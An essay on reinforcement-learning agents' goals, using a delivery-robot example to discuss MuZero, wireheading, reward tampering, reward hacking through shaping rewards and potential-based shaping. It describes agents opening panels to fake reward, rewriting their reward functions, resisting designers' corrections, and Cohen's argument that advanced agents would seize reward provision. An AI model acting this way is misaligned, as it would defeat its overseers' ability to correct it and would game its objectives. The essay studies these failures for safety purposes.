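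MuZero does not meet even the narrower standard. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 30 agents trained to balance a pole on a cart, 30 trained to land a spacecraft and 20 trained to play the Atari game Breakout. Their models predicted rewards accurately one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew with each further step, even for the policy that had gathered the data. Across all possible short sequences of actions, a model's reward predictions were worse for sequences its agent was less likely to choose. On the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

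He and colleagues then tested how much the models alone could contribute to planning. They removed the policy's guidance from the search and replaced the stored values with random play inside the model. The search still worked to some extent on the pole task but failed completely on the other two. When they restored the policy's guidance, planning beat the policy alone on the two control tasks, though by much less than planning with a perfect model did. They think the policy helps partly by keeping the search among actions that the model predicts well.

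Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on five games with an extra network that turned its internal states back into pictures. For Go and Gomoku (five-in-a-row), the pictures showed the stones accurately for several imagined moves and then became blurred. The pictures were worse for the Atari games, and in Breakout the ball was sometimes missing. Longer searches still improved play in Go and Gomoku, apparently because the value estimates erred in both directions and averaging cancelled many of the errors. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, searches of thousands of simulations made play worse. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) lists the same limitation for this family of methods, that errors in the learned dynamics can bias a search over long horizons.

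The original MuZero's internal states probably resemble the screen less than these pictures suggest, because the extra network also helped to train the states shown here, and Schrittwieser and colleagues' version has no such network. Still, in both studies MuZero predicted best in familiar situations. This is a problem if its reward changes, because the alternatives it then needs are the ones it has explored least. The successor robot on the landing had a similar problem, because it predicted what would happen if it kept acting for its old ends.

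### The event, the signal or the score

After many deliveries, the robot's reward model predicts a reward of 10 when the robot enters the office with the parcel. An observer could say that the robot's final end is the delivery, the reward signal (a 10 arriving at its receiver), or whatever the model scores highly. Under ordinary conditions, the robot would take the parcel to the office with any of these ends.

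A delivery robot's reward model may come to rely on the pattern of the office doormat. If someone then moves the mat to a corridor, the model predicts a reward of 10 there, as it did at the office, and the robot goes to the mat. If the robot's end is to make deliveries, it has mistaken the corridor for the office, but if its end is whatever its model scores highly, it has made no mistake. When the mat brings no reward, the prediction falls, much as a false belief gives way to evidence. This is a reason to treat the reward model as a set of beliefs about reward rather than a set of ends. If the model is frozen, though, the robot will visit the mat every morning whatever happens there, and its high score for the mat works just like a desire.

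In board games, MuZero's search can continue past the end of the game, where there is no more reward, and its designers expect the network to keep giving the final result as the value. Guei and colleagues found that in Gomoku it does so accurately for about ten imagined moves after the game ends. In one search, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value estimate still favoured Black. The return from a finished game is zero by definition, so MuZero's value for a game already won is not a forecast of future reward. It is the closest thing in the program to treating a win as worth having for its own sake, although the standard mapping would place that in the reward.

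To separate the event from the signal, suppose the landing has a service panel that, once opened, makes the robot's receiver register 10 at every step from then on, whether or not the robot delivers anything. A robot that wants deliveries has no reason to open the panel. For a robot that wants the signal, opening it is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, ten times as much as the office.

### Agents that control their own input

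Opening the panel would be wireheading. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a formal model in which an agent can alter its own input. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate wireheading with a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a more intelligent one may realise that it can modify its sensors to always report a 1.

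Their analysis covers a single choice followed by a single reward. A reinforcement learner ranks each action by the reward it expects to observe:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

Here B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, B(r | s) is its probability of then observing reward r, and the sum covers all states and rewards. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should instead maximise a utility function u, defined over the states in its model:

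V(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s)

Suppose the robot on the landing finds the office door locked one time in five. Going forward has an expected reward of 8, and opening the panel guarantees 10, so the first formula favours the panel. If u is 10 for a delivery and 0 for anything else, the second formula gives 8 for going forward and 0 for the panel. The robot correctly predicts that the panel would produce a reward of 10, but the second formula doesn't include the reward signal. Everitt and Hutter compare the first agent to someone who would enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined machine, which provides delightful illusions for life, and the second to someone who would refuse.

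Hibbard's proposal is hard to carry out because someone has to write u as a function of the agent's own internal states. MuZero's internal states have no labels, so its designers could not identify the one that represents the parcel having arrived.

Everitt and Hutter therefore let the agent learn its utility function, using reward as evidence. They prove that if the agent's learning rule assumes that observed reward always equals true utility, the agent ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does. Suppose the robot uses this rule and starts out 90% sure that an open panel is worth nothing to its designer, with a 10% chance that it is worth 10. If it opens the panel and sees a reward of 10, it discards every utility function that gives the open panel any other value, and concludes that open panels are worth 10. It can foresee this, so it opens the panel.

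Everitt and Hutter's solution is to forbid some actions. For each state an action might lead to, the agent compares the probability of *observing* each reward there with the probability that the state really is worth that much. With the panel open, the robot is certain to observe a 10 but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the state is worth 10, so it is not allowed to open the panel. In the office the two probabilities agree. They prove that an agent limited to permitted actions judges them only by the states they lead to, given its current beliefs about utility.

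This result qualifies de Font-Reaulx's claim that an agent has no reason to manufacture reward if it treats reward as evidence. The agent also needs some idea of when that evidence is false. Everitt and Hutter's agent gets this from its initial beliefs, but they acknowledge that nobody has a robust way of choosing those beliefs for a realistic agent.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

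An agent might also alter the reward function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from interfering with the information that the reward function receives, which is closer to what the chess program did. The paper's running example is an agent that earns 1 at each step for every diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for every rock. Suppose the agent has time to bring in either one diamond or three rocks, and can also rewrite its reward function so that rocks count as diamonds. To get the most reward, it should rewrite the function and then collect the rocks, earning 3 at each step instead of 1.

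Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, recommend a design principle called current-RF (reward function) optimization. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current reward function, even if the plan would replace that function. If a plan would rewrite the function and leave three rocks in the goal area, the agent still scores that outcome −3, so it gains nothing by rewriting the function.

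Current-RF optimization needs an agent that can apply the reward function itself to imagined situations. MuZero does something similar when it scores imagined futures with its current reward model, but it trains that model to predict whatever reward arrives. If the agent had once rewritten its reward function and received 3 for rocks, the model would come to predict 3 for doing so again. MuZero, like animals, can only guess at the function from the rewards it has received.

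Judging plans by its present reward function also gives the agent a reason to resist correction. If the designer decides that rocks are valuable after all, the agent will expect the change to make it do things that score badly by its present function. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such an update as another form of tampering. A person who refuses to try a drug because she would then care about nothing else is in the same position. Both judge the change by their present ends, which is a virtue only when those ends are good.

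The formal results of Everitt and colleagues are about incentives. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Under this definition, a robot could have an instrumental goal to open the panel without ever having thought of it. They also note that their diagrams can prove that an agent lacks such a goal, but not that it has one.

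### Would an advanced agent decide that the signal is its goal?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would think of intervening in how its reward is provided. If people reward an agent to show that something in the world pleases them, and leave it to work out what, it may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward. They write that "no observation can refute that".

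The delivery robot's evidence is ambiguous in this way. Every delivery has come with a signal, so the robot cannot learn from deliveries which of the two is its goal, and its initial probabilities don't change. Going to the office is worth 10 either way, while opening the panel is worth 100 if the signal is the goal and nothing if it isn't. A robot that gives the signal more than a 10% chance of being its goal should open the panel. This argument is powerful because it works even if the robot thinks the signal probably isn't its goal.

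According to the University of Oxford's summary, Cohen and colleagues conclude that an advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen identifies six assumptions behind the argument, gives his credence in each, and puts the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone above 35%.

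Several of the argument's assumptions are open to dispute. It assumes that the agent plans over a long period. If the robot counted only its next reward, the panel would be worth 10, no more than the office. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness, imitating people and avoiding risk as possible remedies, but they have concerns about all three. The argument also assumes that the agent does not start out strongly favouring ordinary events over signals. If the robot gives the signal a 1% chance of being the goal, the panel is worth only 1 to it. A defender can answer that the possible gain grows with the agent's patience. With a discount factor of 0.999, the panel would be worth 10,000 if the signal were the goal, so even a 1% chance would be enough.

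MuZero has one reward model, which predicts one number for each step it simulates, and it does not weigh rival hypotheses about its goal. If it has never opened a particular panel, the predicted reward for opening it could be almost anything, and because the search favours familiar moves, it might not include that move at all. This is reassuring about MuZero but not about the advanced agents in the argument, which are assumed to be much better at predicting unfamiliar things.

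The most important objection is that an agent can work out what would produce reward without wanting it. Everitt and colleagues mention the rats that Olds and Milner fitted in 1954 with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. The rats became addicted to pressing the button that switched on the current, and even forgot to eat and sleep. But they had felt the current before they wanted it, so the experiment does not show that a rat that understood the electrode beforehand would have looked for the button.

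### Learned evaluations as desires

Byrnes makes this objection into a general account of planning agents. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he imagines an agent that starts with no desires, and a "little demon", standing for the learning rule, that can edit its desires. If the agent has "10 points of desire" for something and then gets a reward of −5 when it happens, the rule lowers that desire towards −5. The rule has no understanding of the world, so it adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent happened to be thinking about. The desires are the agent's learned evaluations of concepts in its world model. Byrnes holds that the agent and the learning rule together make a reward maximiser, but that the planning agent pursues its desires.

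Byrnes explains why a planner needs a reward model as well as a value function. The robot's value estimate is 10 on the landing and 0 in the office. Without a reward model, the robot could not tell whether the estimate dropped because it had collected its reward or because its estimates were inconsistent. A planner can also imagine futures to find inconsistencies between its reward model and its value function, and then revise one to fit the other. Dreamer does something like this when it practises. In such an agent the values depend on the reward model, as derived desires depend on final ones. The reward model in turn depends on the rewards received, so it can count as the agent's final desires only if experience can correct final desires.

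Byrnes thinks that whether the robot would come to want the signal depends on details such as which concepts it learned first. Suppose it predicts reward by adding up weights for the features of a situation, as the successor robot did, and "in the office" already has a weight of 10. It then learns that its receiver registers a 10 on every delivery, and adds a feature for that with a weight of 0. At the next delivery it predicts 10 and receives 10, so the learning rule has no error to correct. The weight for the signal stays at 0, and the robot understands its receiver without caring about it. Psychologists call the equivalent effect in animals blocking. If the robot had had both features from the start, each would have ended up with a weight of 5.

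Byrnes would say that the robot with two weights of 5 has a weak wireheading drive, meaning that it wants reward among other things. He expects this to be more common than a strong drive, in which the agent wants only reward, and thinks that almost all people have the weak kind. A weak drive can still be harmful. The signal alone is now worth 5 per step to the robot, so the open panel is worth 50, which is more than the office. The robot in the first case avoids this only because it has no weight for the signal, and one accidental opening of the panel would change that by bringing an unpredicted reward of 10.

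Cohen's argument and Byrnes's account differ over how an agent's evaluations relate to its knowledge. If the agent scores a plan by its best overall prediction of the reward that will arrive, then understanding the panel is enough to make the panel attractive. If it scores plans by desires attached to particular concepts, that knowledge can stay in its model of the world without affecting the evaluation, just as Adams's heavily trained rats knew that the pellets were bad and still pressed the lever. An engineer could build either kind of agent. A commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly argues that reasoning about agents that maximise future reward may not fit reinforcement learners in general but can fit planners designed to work that way.

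Byrnes also considers how an agent might feel about having its desires edited. He prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and would not mind if that changed, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. He expects that an agent that understands its own learning rule will by default try to sabotage the rule, unless the rule has also taught it to welcome the editing. Such an agent would resist correction as agents do under current-RF optimization, though nobody designed it to.

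Byrnes uses "desire" for anything that tips an agent towards one option over another, including a craving for another cigarette. This makes it easy to say that planners have desires, but we then need a further test to distinguish wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means. In Byrnes's sense, the pacing robot has a desire for the landing, though that desire no longer serves any end it has.

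### Planning and acting for reasons

Planning may also affect whether an agent acts for reasons. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks that those that search forward using a model of their environment can do something more, which we can reasonably call acting for reasons. In another paper, on machine learning and functions, Butlin argues that reinforcement learning, unlike the supervised learning that produces spam filters and image classifiers, is the kind of process that gives rise to goals.

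On this view, a robot that looks up the number 9 has a goal, and a robot that goes forward because it predicts that this leads to the office, and the office to a reward, also has a reason. MuZero acts for a reason when it searches. Dreamer looks ahead only during training, so its later actions seem not to qualify, even though it learned them by imagining their consequences. This may be too strict, since a woman who worked out yesterday which train to catch, and boards it today without thinking, is still acting for a reason. But she would get off if she heard that the train now goes somewhere else, whereas Dreamer's actor would not adjust to such a change until it had trained again.

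*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a related condition, that an agent must be able to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. By that standard MuZero has agency, but unevenly. He and colleagues found that its predictions are good for the actions it was likely to take anyway and poor for the rest. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following its policy without comparing alternatives. This suggests that its search often provides a reason for a move it would have made anyway.

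## Shaping rewards that agents pursue instead of the intended goal

The robots kept walking to the office because their estimates did not yet reflect a change in the reward function. An agent can also go wrong when all its estimates are correct, if the designer has added a reward that is easier to collect than the reward for the intended goal.

Designers add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for partial progress, because the real reward can be very hard to find. The delivery robot can reach the office by chance in two moves. If the route took 20 correct turns in a row, with two options at each, a robot moving at random would get there about once in a million attempts and would learn nothing from the others. The learner adds shaping rewards to its return like any other reward.

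### A bicycle, a soccer player and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a target. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?), explains how it learned to balance. At each step the agent sensed how far the bicycle was leaning and how far the handlebars were turned, then chose how hard to turn them and whether to shift its weight. The only reward signal was a penalty for falling over. On average the agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

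Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to ride a bicycle to a target a kilometre away. A wobbling bicycle would hardly ever reach it by chance, so they also rewarded the agent for riding towards it. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because they had not punished it for riding away from the target. On a 20-metre circle, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant target and then 40 metres further away. The agent earned reward on the first half of each lap and lost none on the second, so it could keep earning the same reward. If its reward had tracked its distance from the target in both directions, as in Juechems and Summerfield's account, the second half would have taken away about as much reward as the first half gave.

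David Andre and Astro Teller had similar trouble with a soccer-playing agent. Possession is important in soccer, so they rewarded the agent for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the added reward and gives a form that avoids them.

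The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is probably the most famous case. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. Most people think the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

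The targets were part of the original game, not something OpenAI had added to help the agent learn. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. This works for most human players because they already want to finish the race, but the agent was trained only to increase its score.

### A robot that never delivers

Suppose the delivery robot's designer decides to encourage it by paying 3 each time it arrives on the landing. The robot can now go from the hall to the landing, back to the hall, and to the landing again, for as long as it likes. It collects 3 on every second move, and two moves of discounting shrink each payment by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Starting from the hall, the loop is worth

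3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8

Going on to the office from the landing is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. So the best policy under the new reward function is to walk back and forth forever and never deliver the parcel.

To find the largest safe bonus, call it b and set the two courses equal:

b/(1 − 0.81) = b + 9

This gives b = 9 × 0.19/0.81, or about 2.1. With a smaller bonus the best policy still delivers the parcel.

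| Bonus for each arrival | Deliver | Loop | Side door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15.8 | 5 |

For a discount factor γ, the threshold is 10(1 − γ²)/γ. A robot with a discount factor of 0.99 would loop for any bonus above about 0.2, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 would need a bonus of more than 15. More patient agents are easier to distract because they give more weight to later laps. Klassen's example has no discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent that repeats the pair often enough will earn more than 100.

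A designer might not notice the problem at first. Suppose the robot has learned to deliver parcels with the bonus of 3 in place, so that its stored numbers are 12 for going forward from the hall and 10 for entering the office. It has never gone back from the landing, so its number for doing so is still 0. It occasionally moves at random, and each time it happens to go back, that number moves towards 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the number rises to 5.4, 8.1, 9.45 and then 10.1. After the fourth step back, it exceeds the 10 for entering the office, so the robot goes back to the hall instead and stops delivering, except by accident. If the designer had stopped training before then, the robot would have seemed to work as intended.

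### Which substitutes are safe?

A proxy is a reward function that a designer uses in place of the true reward function, the one she cares about. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues define a proxy as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward function. If no such pair exists, an agent that improves according to the proxy can never get worse according to the true reward function.

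They give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for someone who cares equally about all three. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is not hackable, because it never ranks cleaning one room above cleaning two. Ignoring differences between rooms can be safe too. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each never reverses the order of two plans. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, and the proxy ranks it lower.

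By this definition, a bonus of 1 already makes the delivery robot's reward function hackable. Delivering the parcel is still the best course, but looping (5.3) now ranks above the side door (5), though it achieves nothing. With a bonus of 0.5, looping is worth only 2.6 and the three courses are in the right order. But the robot could also choose between courses at random. Suppose it delivers with probability 0.45 and otherwise loops all day. Without the bonus, this policy is worth 0.45 × 9 = 4.05, less than the side door. With the bonus, it is worth about 5.7, more than the side door.

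The reversal happens because the bonus changes the side door's value relative to the best and worst courses. Without the bonus, the side door is as good as a gamble with a 56% chance of delivering and a 44% chance of looping. With a bonus of 0.5, it is only as good as a gamble with a 35% chance of delivering. If the chance of delivering is between 35% and 56%, the side door is better than the gamble without the bonus but worse with it.

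Skalse and colleagues use a similar argument to show that the problem is general. When an agent can choose any policy, including ones that act at random, a proxy avoids hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward function does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. The same is true when the agent is limited to policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness. But if the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, such as those that never act at random, there is always a safe proxy that differs from the true reward function.

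A hackable proxy can still be harmless. With a bonus of 0.5, any delivery robot that came close to its best policy would deliver the parcel. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to come across that policy. The researchers also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which training on hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

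Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens when a proxy reward is optimised. They generated many small environments, including grids, cliffs and branching trees, and gave each a random true reward function and a series of proxies that differed from it more and more. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard and measured the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and later fell.

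They explain this with geometry. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid with flat sides. Optimising the proxy moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward are roughly aligned, both rise at first. When the policy reaches a side, it can go no further in that direction, so it moves along the side in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. The delivery robot reaches such a limit when it has learned to walk straight to the office. It can then get more bonuses only by delaying the delivery.

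Karwowski and colleagues also found that the effect was less severe in short-sighted agents, as the delivery robot's threshold would suggest. The 19.3% does not estimate how often designers run into this problem, because the experiments counted any fall in true reward, however small, and used random mixtures as proxies. A designer chooses rewards that she expects to help and can change them after seeing the agent misbehave.

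### How experts write reward functions

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise designers to use reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that Sutton and Barto break this rule in one example by adding a bonus for actions the agent has not tried recently. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

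They then watched as 30 people with training in reinforcement learning designed a reward function for a small task. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not being hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, so it has to keep going back to the water. Each participant chose a reward for each of four conditions (hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither), as well as a learning algorithm and its settings. The ten participants whose agents did best would get an extra $10.

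Although every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, 97% of participants added shaping rewards. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final reward functions had a best policy that was also best for the task, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. The participant set the rewards at 1 for neither, −1 for both, 0.3 for only hungry and −0.35 for only thirsty. Under these rewards, an agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever. It gets 0.3 at nearly every step and never eats, even though the ranking behind the rewards sounds sensible.

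Most participants (83%) compared conditions in this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues think this is the main reason that the reward functions failed. The delivery robot's designer made the same mistake. Rewards of 0 for being in the hall, 3 for being on the landing with a parcel and 10 for being in the office rank the places correctly, but the designer didn't account for how often the robot could collect them. Knowing about the danger doesn't always prevent it. One participant warned that an agent might prefer to collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food, but still wrote a reward function that had this effect when the food was far away.

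The participants were mostly students with an hour to work on a toy problem, so professional teams may do better, though there is some evidence that they have similar problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. In *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial on training small wheeled robots in simulation, the reward is the robot's forward speed multiplied by how well it faces the direction of its command. When the command points behind the robot, driving backwards makes both numbers negative and their product positive, so the robots learned to reverse. Robotics still depends on reward design, and *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) lists the need for complex reward engineering among the limitations of using reinforcement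 learning to control humanoid robots.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function that works well for one learning algorithm can be useless for another. The same four rewards produced a total score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. They recommend defining two reward functions, one to state the task and another for the agent to learn from, which is treated as a setting of the learning algorithm and adjusted until the agent learns well.

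### Whose end has been replaced?

On the standard mapping, the looping robot has a final desire to arrive on the landing, because each arrival is itself rewarded. It still has a final desire for the office too, which is worth more to it than any single arrival, but it stays away because entering the office would end the arrivals. A novelist can be in the same position if she wants her book published but enjoys revising it so much that she never sends it off. The boat's agent had no such conflict, since the score did not directly reward progress around the course.

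The designer wanted the robot to go to the landing only as a step towards delivering the parcel, but the robot never had that end. A robot with a bonus of 1 also has a final desire for the landing, though it delivers its parcel every morning and seems to want just what its designer wants. If the designer then cuts the office reward to 0 and a planner with this bonus learns of it, the planner will walk back and forth between the hall and the landing, because that is worth 5.3 and taking the side door is worth only 5. The planner without a bonus took the side door. Earlier robots also paced between the hall and the landing, but only until experience corrected their stored values. This robot's values are already correct, so more experience will only confirm them.

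The looping robot has not mistaken a means for an end, although OpenAI's researchers use similar language when they write of designing goals that agents cannot misinterpret. Mill's lovers of money first wanted it for what it buys, but the robot may never have valued the landing only as a means, if the designer gave the bonus from the start. The robot has also made no mistake, since it expects 15.8 from looping and gets 15.8.

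It was the designer who treated a means as an end. She valued arrivals only because they lead to deliveries, but she rewarded them as ends in themselves. The participant whose agent drank forever did the same with thirst, which matters in that task only because a thirsty agent cannot eat. Both people knew the goal, which was to deliver the parcel in one task and to eat in the other. Their mistake was in how they specified the reward. A fixed reward for each arrival, for example, is given even when no delivery follows.

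Randløv's article suggests another reading, on which shaping doesn't change the agent's ends. She imagines an agent that runs a factory machine and is punished when the temperature gets too high. The agent, she writes, is indifferent to the temperature itself, which matters to it only because it has learned that high temperatures bring punishment. On this reading the agent's one final end is the reward signal, and everything else is a means to it. The bicycle that rode in circles wanted the same thing that a bicycle on its way to the target would have wanted, and had found a better way of getting it. But we would also expect an agent that wants to ride towards the target to circle, so the circling doesn't show that the agent wants the signal. To tell which it wants, one would need something like the service panel on the landing, which produces the signal without the rewarded event.

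One kind of agent can mistake a means for an end. In inverse reward design, a method from 2017, the agent treats the reward function it was given as evidence about what its designer wants. De Font-Reaulx's account of reward as evidence has the same structure. Booth and colleagues think their results support inverse reward design, because many of their participants wrote reward functions that were right for easy layouts but wrong for hard ones. A delivery robot that used this method might take the reward of 3 for the landing as a sign that its designer wants parcels to get closer to the office. If it decided instead that she wanted arrivals for their own sake, it would be wrong about its own end, and she could correct it by giving it more evidence. An ordinary reinforcement learner cannot make this mistake, because the reward for the next arrival comes as it predicted.

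## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The robot that walked back and forth forever earned 3 each time it arrived on the landing and lost nothing when it left. A designer who still wants to reward progress can penalize the robot for leaving. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how large the penalty has to be, and proved that shaping rewards of this kind never change which policies are best. Their theorem is a problem for the standard mapping, because a designer can use it to give several robots very different rewards and still have them all make the same choices.

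### Charging for departures

The designer first assigns each state a number, called its potential and written Φ (a capital phi). A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potentials to a landscape in which the agent gains reward by climbing and loses reward by coming down.

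Suppose the landing has a potential of 10, while the hall and the places where the task ends have 0. Arriving on the landing now earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving it in either direction reduces the reward by 10, so entering the office earns 10 − 10 = 0 and going back to the hall earns −10. A lap from the hall to the landing and back is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as before the designer added anything. The old bonus of 3 would also have been safe if each departure from the landing had carried a penalty of 3/0.9, or about 3.3.

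Under the new rewards, going forward from the hall is worth 9 and the side door is worth 5, as before. On the landing, going into the office is worth 0 and going back is worth −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. The robot still delivers its parcel, although arriving on the landing now earns the largest reward and the delivery earns none.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Take any course of action that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

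[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. After n steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as n grows if the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, it is zero if the final state has a potential of 0. Shaping therefore changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent can't choose that state, so the same policy has the highest expected return with or without shaping.

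Klassen notes that the same subtraction holds for the values of every policy, not just the best one:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Q′ is the action value under the shaped rewards. Nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal, and every policy keeps its place in the ranking. This meets Skalse and colleagues' strict standard for an unhackable proxy. Klassen removes the loop from the undiscounted example by replacing the bonus of 3 with a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4, so the two together lose 2, as they did without shaping.

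### Is this the only safe form?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states it, a shaping reward that depends only on the step taken must be potential-based if it has to preserve the best policies without any assumptions about the task's transitions or rewards. The result also allows all rewards to be multiplied by a positive number. Any other shaping reward of this type therefore changes the best policy in some task, though it may be harmless in the task at hand.

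In this building, a bonus of 1 for arriving on the landing, with no penalty for leaving, doesn't change the best policy, because delivering is still better than looping. If the reward at the office were 4 instead of 10, the best choice without the bonus would be the side door, with a reward of 5, and adding the bonus would make the robot loop instead. So a designer can use this bonus only if they know the building before choosing the shaping reward.

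*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies in a given task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example that is not potential-based, which is to add the task's own reward a second time. The robot would get 20 for the office and 10 for the side door, and would choose as before. The paper proves that no potential could do this, because the extra return depends on what the robot does, whereas the extra return from potentials does not. But doubling the reward is a multiplication that the usual statement already allows, so the bonus of 1 is the more instructive exception.

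### Three robots that make the same choices

Suppose the designer sets each potential to the state's value under the best policy, 9 for the hall and 10 for the landing. Going forward from the hall then earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and entering the office earns 10 − 10 = 0. Taking the side door earns 5 − 9 = −4, and going back from the landing earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. The robot therefore gets zero reward for each correct action and a negative reward for each mistake.

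| State | Action | Office robot: reward | value | Landing robot: reward | value | Penalty robot: reward | value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | forward | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | side door | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −4 | −4 |
| Landing | forward (into the office) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Landing | back | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 |

All three robots prefer going forward over the side door by 4, and the office over going back by 1.9. They would agree whatever the building's layout, because the proof makes no assumption about where actions lead. If builders blocked the way into the office and the robots learned of it, all three would switch to the side door, and their margins of preference would again be equal.

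On the standard mapping, the robots have different final ends. The office robot has a final desire to be in the office and a derived desire for the landing. The landing robot has a final desire to arrive on the landing and no desire for the office, which it enters only because going back would be worse. The penalty robot has two aversions and no final desires. It has no derived desires either, because each of its rewards is already the full value of the step. It would choose correctly by considering only its next reward, whereas an office robot that did so would leave by the side door.

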